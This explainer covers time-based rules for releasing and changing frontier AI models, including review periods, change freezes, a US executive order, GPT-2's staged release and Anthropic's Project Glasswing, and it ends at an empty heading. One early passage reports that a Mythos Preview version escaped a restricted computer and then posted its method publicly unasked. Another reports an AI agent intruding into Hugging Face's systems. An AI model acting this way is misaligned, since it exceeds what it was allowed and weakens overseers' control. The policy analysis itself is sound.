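# Time-based restrictions on releasing, fine-tuning and changing frontier AI models

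## How AI models are released and changed, and what a timing rule can restrict

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, and governments, researchers and the companies have proposed rules about when a company may release a model, train it further or alter it once people depend on it. A timing rule permits, forbids or requires an action on a model depending on the date or how much time has passed. Some timing rules make a developer wait before release so that outsiders can test the model. Others require the developer to keep a model unchanged for some weeks, or to stop training altogether. How much a rule can achieve depends on which step it restricts and whether the developer can reverse that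 step.

### From training to release

A model is mostly a very long list of learned numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. Text passes through layers of simple calculating units and comes out as an answer, and the weights set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The training software runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model, for instance by rewarding the answers people prefer. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against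 harmful requests, to make a product.

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages. Its *System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's training and tests, explains that the company saved "snapshots" of the model at various points in training. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested that it was ready. This time the gains in capability worried the company enough that it held the first usable version back for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen sets of checks. Internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model, began on 24 February 2026, and staff used several successive versions over the following weeks. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and opened it to trusted partners, selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It kept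 the model from the general public largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

The 24-hour check found no evidence of coherent hidden goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored use. In one later test, an early version broke out of a restricted computer, as the tester had asked, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic attributed the miss partly to tests that could not imitate long working sessions and partly to the short window, which focused attention on the most blatant failures. All of this happened in the 42 days between first internal use and the announcement, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered any of it.

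Mythos Preview was released only to trusted partners, so Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, illustrates the remaining steps. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot opened hosted access, which let users send requests to the model and receive answers but not download its weights. On 27 July it published the weights, making Kimi K3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. In practice, hardware limits who can run it, since Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Developers can also skip steps. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all had downloadable weights on the day they were announced.

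A developer can reverse nearly every step it takes before releasing a model's weights. It can abandon a training run, return to an earlier snapshot, bar its own staff from a model, end a partner's access or shut down a hosted service. Once the weights have been copied, nobody can recall them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the flawed copies stay in circulation, and Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove their safeguards.

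Even the reversible steps are harder to undo than they appear. The weights of a hosted model can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Other developers can also train a smaller model on a hosted model's answers, a method known as distillation, and keep it after the service closes. Switching a model off also does not undo what it did while it was running. In July 2026 an intruding AI agent compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that OpenAI, in its own investigation, identified an internal-only research model as the main driver.

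### Four kinds of change

Developers keep changing a model after its release, in four main ways. New large-scale training produces new weights, and usually a model with a new name. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights. The other two ways leave the weights unchanged. The developer can change the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions it supplies to the model along with each user's request. It can also change the serving software, which runs the model, sends requests to the right machines and returns the answers.

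Fine-tuning a model costs far less than pre-training one. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the outputs of a stronger one, excluding pre-training. They also find that gains in capability have increasingly come from work done after pre-training. So a rule that restricts only very large training runs would leave developers a cheap and effective way to make a model more capable.

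A model may behave differently for users even if its weights stay the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a frontier system can do depends on context, prompting and the tools connected to it, and several incidents show this. On 14 May 2025, for example, somebody at xAI, or with access to its systems, changed the prompt of the company's chatbot Grok without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement carried by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

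An authorised change can also have unintended effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction meant to make its models less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the models write worse code, and Anthropic removed it four days later, according to the company's review. The instruction was one of three product changes that led to six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The model weights did not change during this time, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

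The serving software can also change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) places them in the underlying infrastructure, request routing and the process that prepares the model's code for different chips.

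A timing rule therefore has to define what counts as a change. A rule about weights is precise, but it would not have applied to any of the incidents just described. A rule about behaviour would have applied to all of them, but also to many routine repairs. A rule that lists the layers it covers seems more workable than either, though the list would need updating as products change.

### Five timing rules

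Proposed timing rules take five main forms. A review period is a set time before release in which an outside body may test the model. A head-start window, also called defender-first access, lets selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, use a model before everyone else. A change freeze bars changes to a model already in use for a period, except in emergencies. A pause halts training or development for a set time or until a condition is met. A re-assessment clock requires a model to be evaluated again after a set time or amount of further training.

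| Rule | What starts the clock | What stops it | Step it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review period | The developer gives the model to the reviewer | The set time runs out, or the reviewer finishes early if the rule allows it | Release |
| Head-start window | Selected defenders receive access | The set time runs out | Access for everyone else |
| Change freeze | A date, or an event such as a product launch | The end date | Changes to a model in use |
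| Pause | A date, an order or a warning sign | The set time runs out, or a condition is met | Training or development |
| Re-assessment clock | The last evaluation | A new evaluation | Continued use or further training once the evaluation is overdue |

Unlike the other four clocks, which forbid something while they run, a re-assessment clock lets the developer carry on while it runs and requires a re-assessment when it runs out.

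The main alternative to all five is a condition-based gate, a rule that allows release or change once the model passes a test, whatever the date. Under a pure gate, a well-prepared developer might release in three days, and one whose model keeps failing might never release. Under a pure timing rule, both wait the same number of days, and the rule itself doesn't block the failing model after that. Real arrangements often mix the two. Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview had a 24-hour window, but research leadership also had to review the findings before staff could use the model in their coding tools. A pause that lasts until developers can show a particular safeguard works is close to a gate, except that everything the pause covers stops first.

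A rule that allows "thirty days for review" can mean two things. It can set a minimum wait, so that the developer must hold the release until day 30 even if the testers finish on day five. This protects the testers from pressure but can delay a release after testing is done. The rule can also set a maximum review time, so that the testers must finish by day 30 and the developer may go ahead if they have not. That prevents an endless review, but if the reviewer is overworked, models can be released before their review is finished. The distinction matters for the US thirty-day review, which the next section covers.

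Timing rules also differ in whether they use calendar dates or a period counted from an event. Calendar dates, such as a freeze from 10 December to 5 January, are easy for everyone to plan around, but they apply to finished and unfinished work alike. A period counted from an event adjusts to each model, but it can lead to disputes about when the event took place. For Kimi K3, a fourteen-day period counted from "release" would have ended on 30 July 2026 if release meant hosted access, and on 10 August if it meant publication of the weights. Commey proposes recording four separate milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, availability of the weights, and the point at which a given group can use the model in practice. A rule that named one of these milestones would leave less room for dispute.

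### An urgent fix during a freeze

Suppose a developer has frozen a hosted model from 10 December to 5 January so that its business customers get consistent behaviour over the holidays. On 20 December, a tester finds a prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards against helping with weapons. A fine-tuned version that resists the prompt is ready a day later.

A freeze makes an exception for emergencies, but somebody has to decide what counts as one, and a developer who decides alone could call almost any improvement an emergency. An extra line in the system prompt can be added or removed within hours, whereas fine-tuning might shift the model's behaviour on tasks that have nothing to do with weapons. That makes a prompt change the better stopgap, although Anthropic's experience in April 2026 showed that a single line can do damage that the developer's own tests miss.

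The same episode shows that a freeze on all changes can also block fixes. If one had begun on 17 April, the day after Anthropic added its instruction, the company would have been barred from removing it. Slightly worse code would not have qualified as an emergency, so customers would have had to put up with it until the freeze ended. A sensible freeze would let developers return to the last tested version at any time.

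Other timing rules can also delay the fix. If the repaired model counts as a new release and a thirty-day minimum wait applies from 21 December, it cannot go out until 20 January, two weeks after the freeze has ended. Under a maximum review time of thirty days, a reviewer could clear it before Christmas. A condition-based gate would allow the fix as soon as it passed its test, but customers would have no guarantee of stability. A re-assessment clock could usefully start with the emergency change, so that someone checks the hurried work within, say, two weeks. Most of this matters little for an open-weight model, since the developer can publish repaired weights but cannot make anyone install them.

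### GPT-2's staged release, 2019

Developers were experimenting with release dates well before today's models. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that predicted the next word of a text and could write passable paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company released a much smaller version and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

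OpenAI then used a staged release, publishing a family of models gradually over time. It published a version with 124 million parameters (here meaning weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps gave the company time to study each size before releasing the next, and gave the public time to adapt. In the meantime, four research organisations worked with OpenAI on the larger versions. The standard agreement for such partners required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication, and OpenAI could withhold approval on safety grounds.

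The schedule depended on evidence as well as dates. In August OpenAI planned to release the largest version "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. This was 264 days after the announcement. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

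The wait produced information. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the average score rose from 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters to 6.72 for the one with 774 million, but only to 6.91 for the largest. That small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but that could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not easily observe the most capable malicious groups. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one team had published a similar model.

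## The case for a fixed review period before release

OpenAI alone set GPT-2's release dates, chose the outside testers and decided when the wait was over. Supporters of a review period want a public body to have a fixed period to examine a frontier model before release, whichever company built it. OpenAI has since joined them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, the company asked policymakers to require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce.

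The argument starts with information that only governments have. A developer can measure how well its model finds flaws in software, but it cannot see classified intelligence about what foreign attackers are looking for. OpenAI says no private company can replicate that intelligence, secure computing sites, or government expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence. It also argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

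Findings are also more useful before release, when a developer can still add a safeguard, narrow the launch or cancel it. A developer cannot recall published weights, and even with a hosted model, fines and lawsuits come only after the damage is done. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that federal testing could prevent harm, whereas current policy relies mainly on accountability afterwards.

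One reason to fix the length of the review period is competition. A company that gives outside testers a month loses a month to any rival that doesn't, so requiring the same wait of every company removes that disadvantage. A fixed length also lets testers plan their most time-consuming work, and lets the developer, its customers and its investors know when the wait will end. Otherwise, officials could hold a model back indefinitely without ever making a decision.

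Support for some kind of review is broad. More than 60 conservative leaders, including former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, urged the president to sign an order on the subject and asked for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Policy consultant Michelle De Mooy sharply criticizes how the government has gone about review, but even she concedes the principle. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she notes that models with advanced cyber skills have both civilian and military uses, and that governments have reviewed such technologies before release for decades. This analogy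 with export control is imperfect because fine-tuning can change what a model can do after approval, whereas an encryption product's key length stays the same.

The argument for testing may be right, but a company's endorsement is weak evidence that a particular design is a good one. By September OpenAI was asking for more than it had in June. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported Lehane saying that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and the company's list of requests included mandatory tests of whether a model behaves as intended before deployment. But The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on the list. Such rules may therefore burden smaller rivals much more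 than large companies.

OpenAI's June design also has a large, intentional gap. CAISI would test models and recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, compares this to a government team of mock attackers "wired to a disclosure requirement". This arrangement may still be useful, since a company would find it awkward to publish a serious warning and launch anyway. But Khan points out that it works poorly for the worst cases, because neither disclosure nor later liability undoes a catastrophe.

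### Executive Order 14409

On the day OpenAI's proposal came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order's review is voluntary. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a secret set of tests and a framework under which developers could hand over models early.

The tests, which the order calls a classified benchmarking process, measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies use them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Because the tests measure only cyber skills, a model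 that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would apparently not be covered. OpenAI's proposal also covers biological and other weapons and loss of control.

The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners receive the model early.

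The 30 days end on the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many news reports instead described the period as one before public release, which usually comes later. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, points out that the public typically gets a model after the partner phase, so the practical delay can exceed 30 days. The order also doesn't limit how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model is covered. If a developer waited three weeks for that decision, gave 30 days of access and then spent 12 days with trusted partners, the public would get the model after 63 days without anyone breaking the 30-day limit.

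Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so the government cannot use the order to compel a company to hand over a model. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court (section 5(c)), so a company cannot use it to force an answer on day 31.

The phrase "up to 30 days" is closer to a maximum review time than a minimum wait, since a company could offer ten days and still comply with the order. But the order has no rule for what happens when the time runs out.

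The law firm Ropes & Gray warned early on that a voluntary scheme might not stay voluntary, because widely adopted frameworks tend to become the standard that everyone expects a company to meet. It also noted that, because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. That undercuts one of the main attractions of a fixed period, since a company can hardly plan around a wait if it doesn't know whether it has to wait.

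### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The signed order set a shorter access period than the administration's May draft, which specified 90 days. Gizmodo obtained the full text of the draft, and its access clause matches the final version word for word except for the number of days. Some of the companies in the discussions wanted 14 days, according to CNN reporting cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

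Trump was due to sign the draft in May but called off the signing. The night before, David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary framework might later become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Accounts differ on who else persuaded him. The Washington Post reported last-minute calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both said the conversations came after the decision, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

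On 2 June Trump signed the executive order with a 30-day window, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* described as cut from 90 days in the draft. Neither the draft nor the signed order explains its figure, and 30 days looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes.

Much of the case for 90 days rests on giving defenders a head start. The Pentagon was reportedly going to use the time to examine security-focused models, protect its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws that the models might expose. Fixing such flaws can easily take months. Testing alone might fit into a few weeks, though a later section looks at the evidence on how much testers can find in a given time. Cutting the period to 30 days therefore reduced the defenders' head start more than it weakened testing.

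A thirty-day review also need not delay a launch by thirty days. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before trusted partners received it, so a thirty-day review could have fit within that time, though a ninety-day review could not. However, officials who started early would have spent some of their time reviewing a version that Anthropic was about to replace.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models and the start of GPT-5.6

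On 12 June, about seven weeks before the framework arrived, the government used compulsory powers. The Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreign access to a technology, on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, as the Brennan Center (2026) explained. Amazon's chief executive had already raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, The Next Web (2026) reported.

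The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. In practice, the whole public lost access to the models, for nineteen days by De Mooy's count. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described this as the administration's first order to an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

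The shutdown differed from a review period because it came after the models had launched, with no published criteria and no defined way for customers to regain access. De Mooy describes businesses discovering without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they depended on. Advocates of review can fairly argue that a check before release would have been less disruptive, but only if it would have found whatever worried officials in June. The public record doesn't settle whether it would have.

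Next, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, a family of three models, the most advanced of which is Sol. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web put the number for Sol at roughly 20. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

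On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites the report and argues that the two episodes together amount to government licensing without a law. Opponents of any government approval requirement emphasise this point. OpenAI said it did not believe that this kind of access process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

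The order's only time limit, thirty days, covers the government's access before trusted partners receive a model. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner launch and the public one, which was the 12-day wait that mattered to everyone else with GPT-5.6. The thirty-day limit therefore does little for developers and small businesses that have to wait for the public launch.

Both episodes nevertheless strengthened the argument for written rules. A former technology adviser to the Biden administration told Politico that officials had done no preparatory work and were now running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Lehane made a similar point in July, saying that companies were submitting models for tests before the framework existed and needed a "consistent and repeatable approach".

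### The unpublished framework of August

The administration finished the framework by early August and showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. The order classifies the cyber tests and the coverage threshold but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

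Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describe a thirty-day government review before release, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on its use by the developer's own staff during the review. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It was also unclear which trusted partners would receive models early, or whether a foreign government could be one.

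The framework covers only closed models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it expressly places no restrictions on open models once they are released. This is close to the reverse of what the case for review would support, because a review before release does the most good where release is irreversible, as it is with published weights.

The framework leaves out open-weight models for practical reasons. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and one person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which Chinese companies don't care about. Still, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The exemption also has drawbacks for open-weight developers. Fortune's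 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and some feared that customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have government approval.

### The review of Astra

Observers expected OpenAI's next model family, Astra, to be the first to go through the new framework. Altman demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington in the last days before the framework was due, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*. It was also the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cyber capability, which brings stricter safeguards during development and before release. Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed it. He said participation was optional, "but we of course did it", according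 to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), 30 days after the White House briefing. That was enough time for a full 30-day review, but the dates do not establish that one took place. Officials may well have started testing before the framework was final.

Altman called the process "productive", but whether the testers found anything, or OpenAI changed anything as a result, is not publicly known. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one happened. The Center for AI Safety had earlier reported that, within days of the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Astra does show that a leading developer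 will submit its strongest model for review and still launch it soon afterwards.

De Mooy's remedy would be easy to carry out. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, but keep the technical findings secret. After a dozen reviews, these figures would show whether 30 days was generous or tight. Without them, people debating whether the period should be 14 or 90 days will still have little evidence to go on.

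Later in September OpenAI decided against releasing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company judged the model by its own standards. A reviewer without a veto depends on developers being willing to hold back their own models, and this decision is some evidence that they sometimes are.

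### The September accord and bills in Congress

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and Trump called it morally binding.

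The accord sets no review period, so an outside auditor working under it could take a week or a year. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, counts 308 words in the accord and finds no deadlines, no named auditors and no consequences for a company that ignores it.

Congress has not set a fixed review period. De Mooy's summary of the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, lists transparency rules, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, but mentions no set waiting time before release. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the same problems. The center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, but it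 does not propose how many days a restriction could last.

### When the clock starts, who may extend it and what happens at expiry

The rules governing a review probably matter more than its length, which has attracted most of the attention. De Mooy argues that GPT-5.6 exposed three gaps in the order: nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends.

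The order counts the review period back from the date a developer plans to release a model to partners, so the developer picks when it starts. If the planned date slips, it is unclear whether the government keeps its access for longer. Officials reportedly urged companies in August to submit models as close to their public form as possible. This lets testers examine the right version, but the whole wait then comes when the developer is otherwise ready to launch. Starting earlier saves time but risks testing a version that nobody will use. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this by setting thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. A workable compromise might start the review period when testers receive a near-final version and restart it only if a later change exceeds such a threshold.

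A review period can't start until the developer knows that the rule applies. De Mooy suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, much as export rules once published key lengths for encryption. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) proposes thresholds that a company can check for itself. Its rules would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. Such thresholds are predictable but crude, and De Mooy notes that a developer can arrange its training to stay just under one.

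The sharpest disagreement is about the last day. The table compares what would happen under each approach if the testers had not finished.

| Approach | Who tests | If testing is unfinished when time runs out | What could lengthen the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Federal agencies | No rule | No rule |
| OpenAI | CAISI | The developer may release without penalty | No extension specified |
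| De Mooy | Federal agencies | The developer may release by default | A bounded delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power |
| Khan | CAISI | The deadline moves by a limited time | The extension itself |
| Anthropic | An independent evaluator | Too little time for a sound evaluation counts as a violation | A bar on further releases until the developer corrects the violation |

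De Mooy argues for release by default because officials should have to justify a delay. If a model can't be released until officials finish their review, a slow or understaffed agency faces no consequences for the delay, and the developer has no decision to appeal. Under De Mooy's proposal, the review would have to end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under an identified legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons for any of these outcomes.

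Khan's reply concerns OpenAI's version, which lets a developer release a model if CAISI runs late because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". Khan writes that this automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic". The rule would be weakest when the agency had the most models to examine. Such delays might also be common. Khan estimates that the Obernolte–Trahan draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks the agency would be shorter of experts, whom the companies can pay far more, than of computing power. Khan would either match the funding to the number of evaluations or replace the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

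Release by default also rewards developers for stalling. A company can use up the review period without refusing to cooperate, by taking a week to answer each question or by restricting testers' access. OpenAI's phrase "other constraints" is broad enough to cover a delay that the company caused itself. The obvious fix is to pause the review period while testers are waiting for the developer.

Anthropic suggests, as one option among several, that a government agency could act if an independent evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access". Remedies would range from fines to a ban on deploying further models, and the agency could act only on a short list of violations. An unfinished review would clearly not count as a pass. But because the proposal sets no number of days, someone would have to judge what "sufficient" means, and a developer could not know in advance how long to allow.

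De Mooy and Khan are closer than the labels suggest, since De Mooy's list already includes a bounded delay and Khan's extension has an end. Both could accept a rule that allowed one extension of fixed length, for a stated reason, with the clock paused whenever the developer caused a delay. They would still have to settle what happens if the review is unfinished when the extension ends, and the answer should arguably depend on the type of release. The case for allowing release by default at that point is much weaker for an open-weight model, because nobody can undo the release. Neither OpenAI's default nor De Mooy's distinguishes open-weight models from others.

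Anthropic's paper also includes a time limit on the government. In an emergency, an agency could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under such a rule, the customers who lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June would have known on the first day by what date the models would return if no court upheld the restriction.

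## The case for giving defenders a head start

Unlike a review period, which gives testers time to learn what a model can do, a head-start window gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model finds.

The argument depends on three premises all being true: the model can find weaknesses that attackers could use, defenders who get it first can repair those weaknesses, and attackers will not obtain an equivalent model before the repairs are in place. If defenders can't keep up with what the model finds, they gain little more than a long list of unrepaired weaknesses. The delay also holds back only the defenders if attackers already have a model that is as good.

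Supporters say that releasing the model to everyone at once favours attackers, even though it might seem fairer. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that the patch breaks nothing else, ship it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving both sides the same model speeds up both but still leaves the attacker with the shorter job. A head start can also have a lasting benefit, because attackers who get the model later can't use flaws that defenders have already fixed.

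### How long to keep a software flaw secret

The closest precedent, though only an analogy, comes from ordinary software security. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product usually tells the company privately, waits, and then publishes the details. By convention the wait is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if a patch comes sooner. eWEEK reported that the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws they find, cut its general limit from 180 days to 120, arguing that shorter deadlines make vendors more responsive.

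*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses a mathematical model to find the best delay before a software flaw is made public. In the model, a public body sets this delay, called the protected period, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. With no delay, attackers learn of the flaw while users have no defence. With an unlimited delay, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and users stay exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. The best delay is in between, long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it start work on one.

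This kind of secrecy works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, if vendors patch it faster than others rediscover it, and if attackers need time to work backwards from a published patch to an exploit. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI weakens all three conditions. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the theoretical model in Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for new ones. AI makes that search easy, so keeping individual flaws quiet protects users less than it used to. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defenders' remaining advantage is having the better model first.

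The analogy fails in two ways. First, the clock on a disclosure deadline starts when someone reports a flaw, whereas a head-start window starts when defenders receive the model, before they have found anything. If a defender finds a flaw on day 60 of a 90-day window, only 30 days remain to fix it. A 30-day window allows only a third of the usual 90 days, even for a flaw found on the first day. Second, a vendor that misses a disclosure deadline risks embarrassment over one flaw, whereas the end of a head-start window exposes every unfixed flaw at once, including flaws in software whose maintainers never had access to the model.

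### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced a head start of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

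Anthropic set no end date but expected the work to last "many months", and it promised a public report within 90 days. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That brought the total to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

A week later, 63 days after the announcement, the public got Fable 5 and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, when filters in Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. The company called its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities in June, but only vetted defenders got the hacking skill that justified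 the head start. That skill was still restricted to vetted defenders in October, six months after the announcement, when Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a tiered programme that other security professionals can apply to join.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), said on 22 May that partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

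### What defenders managed to patch

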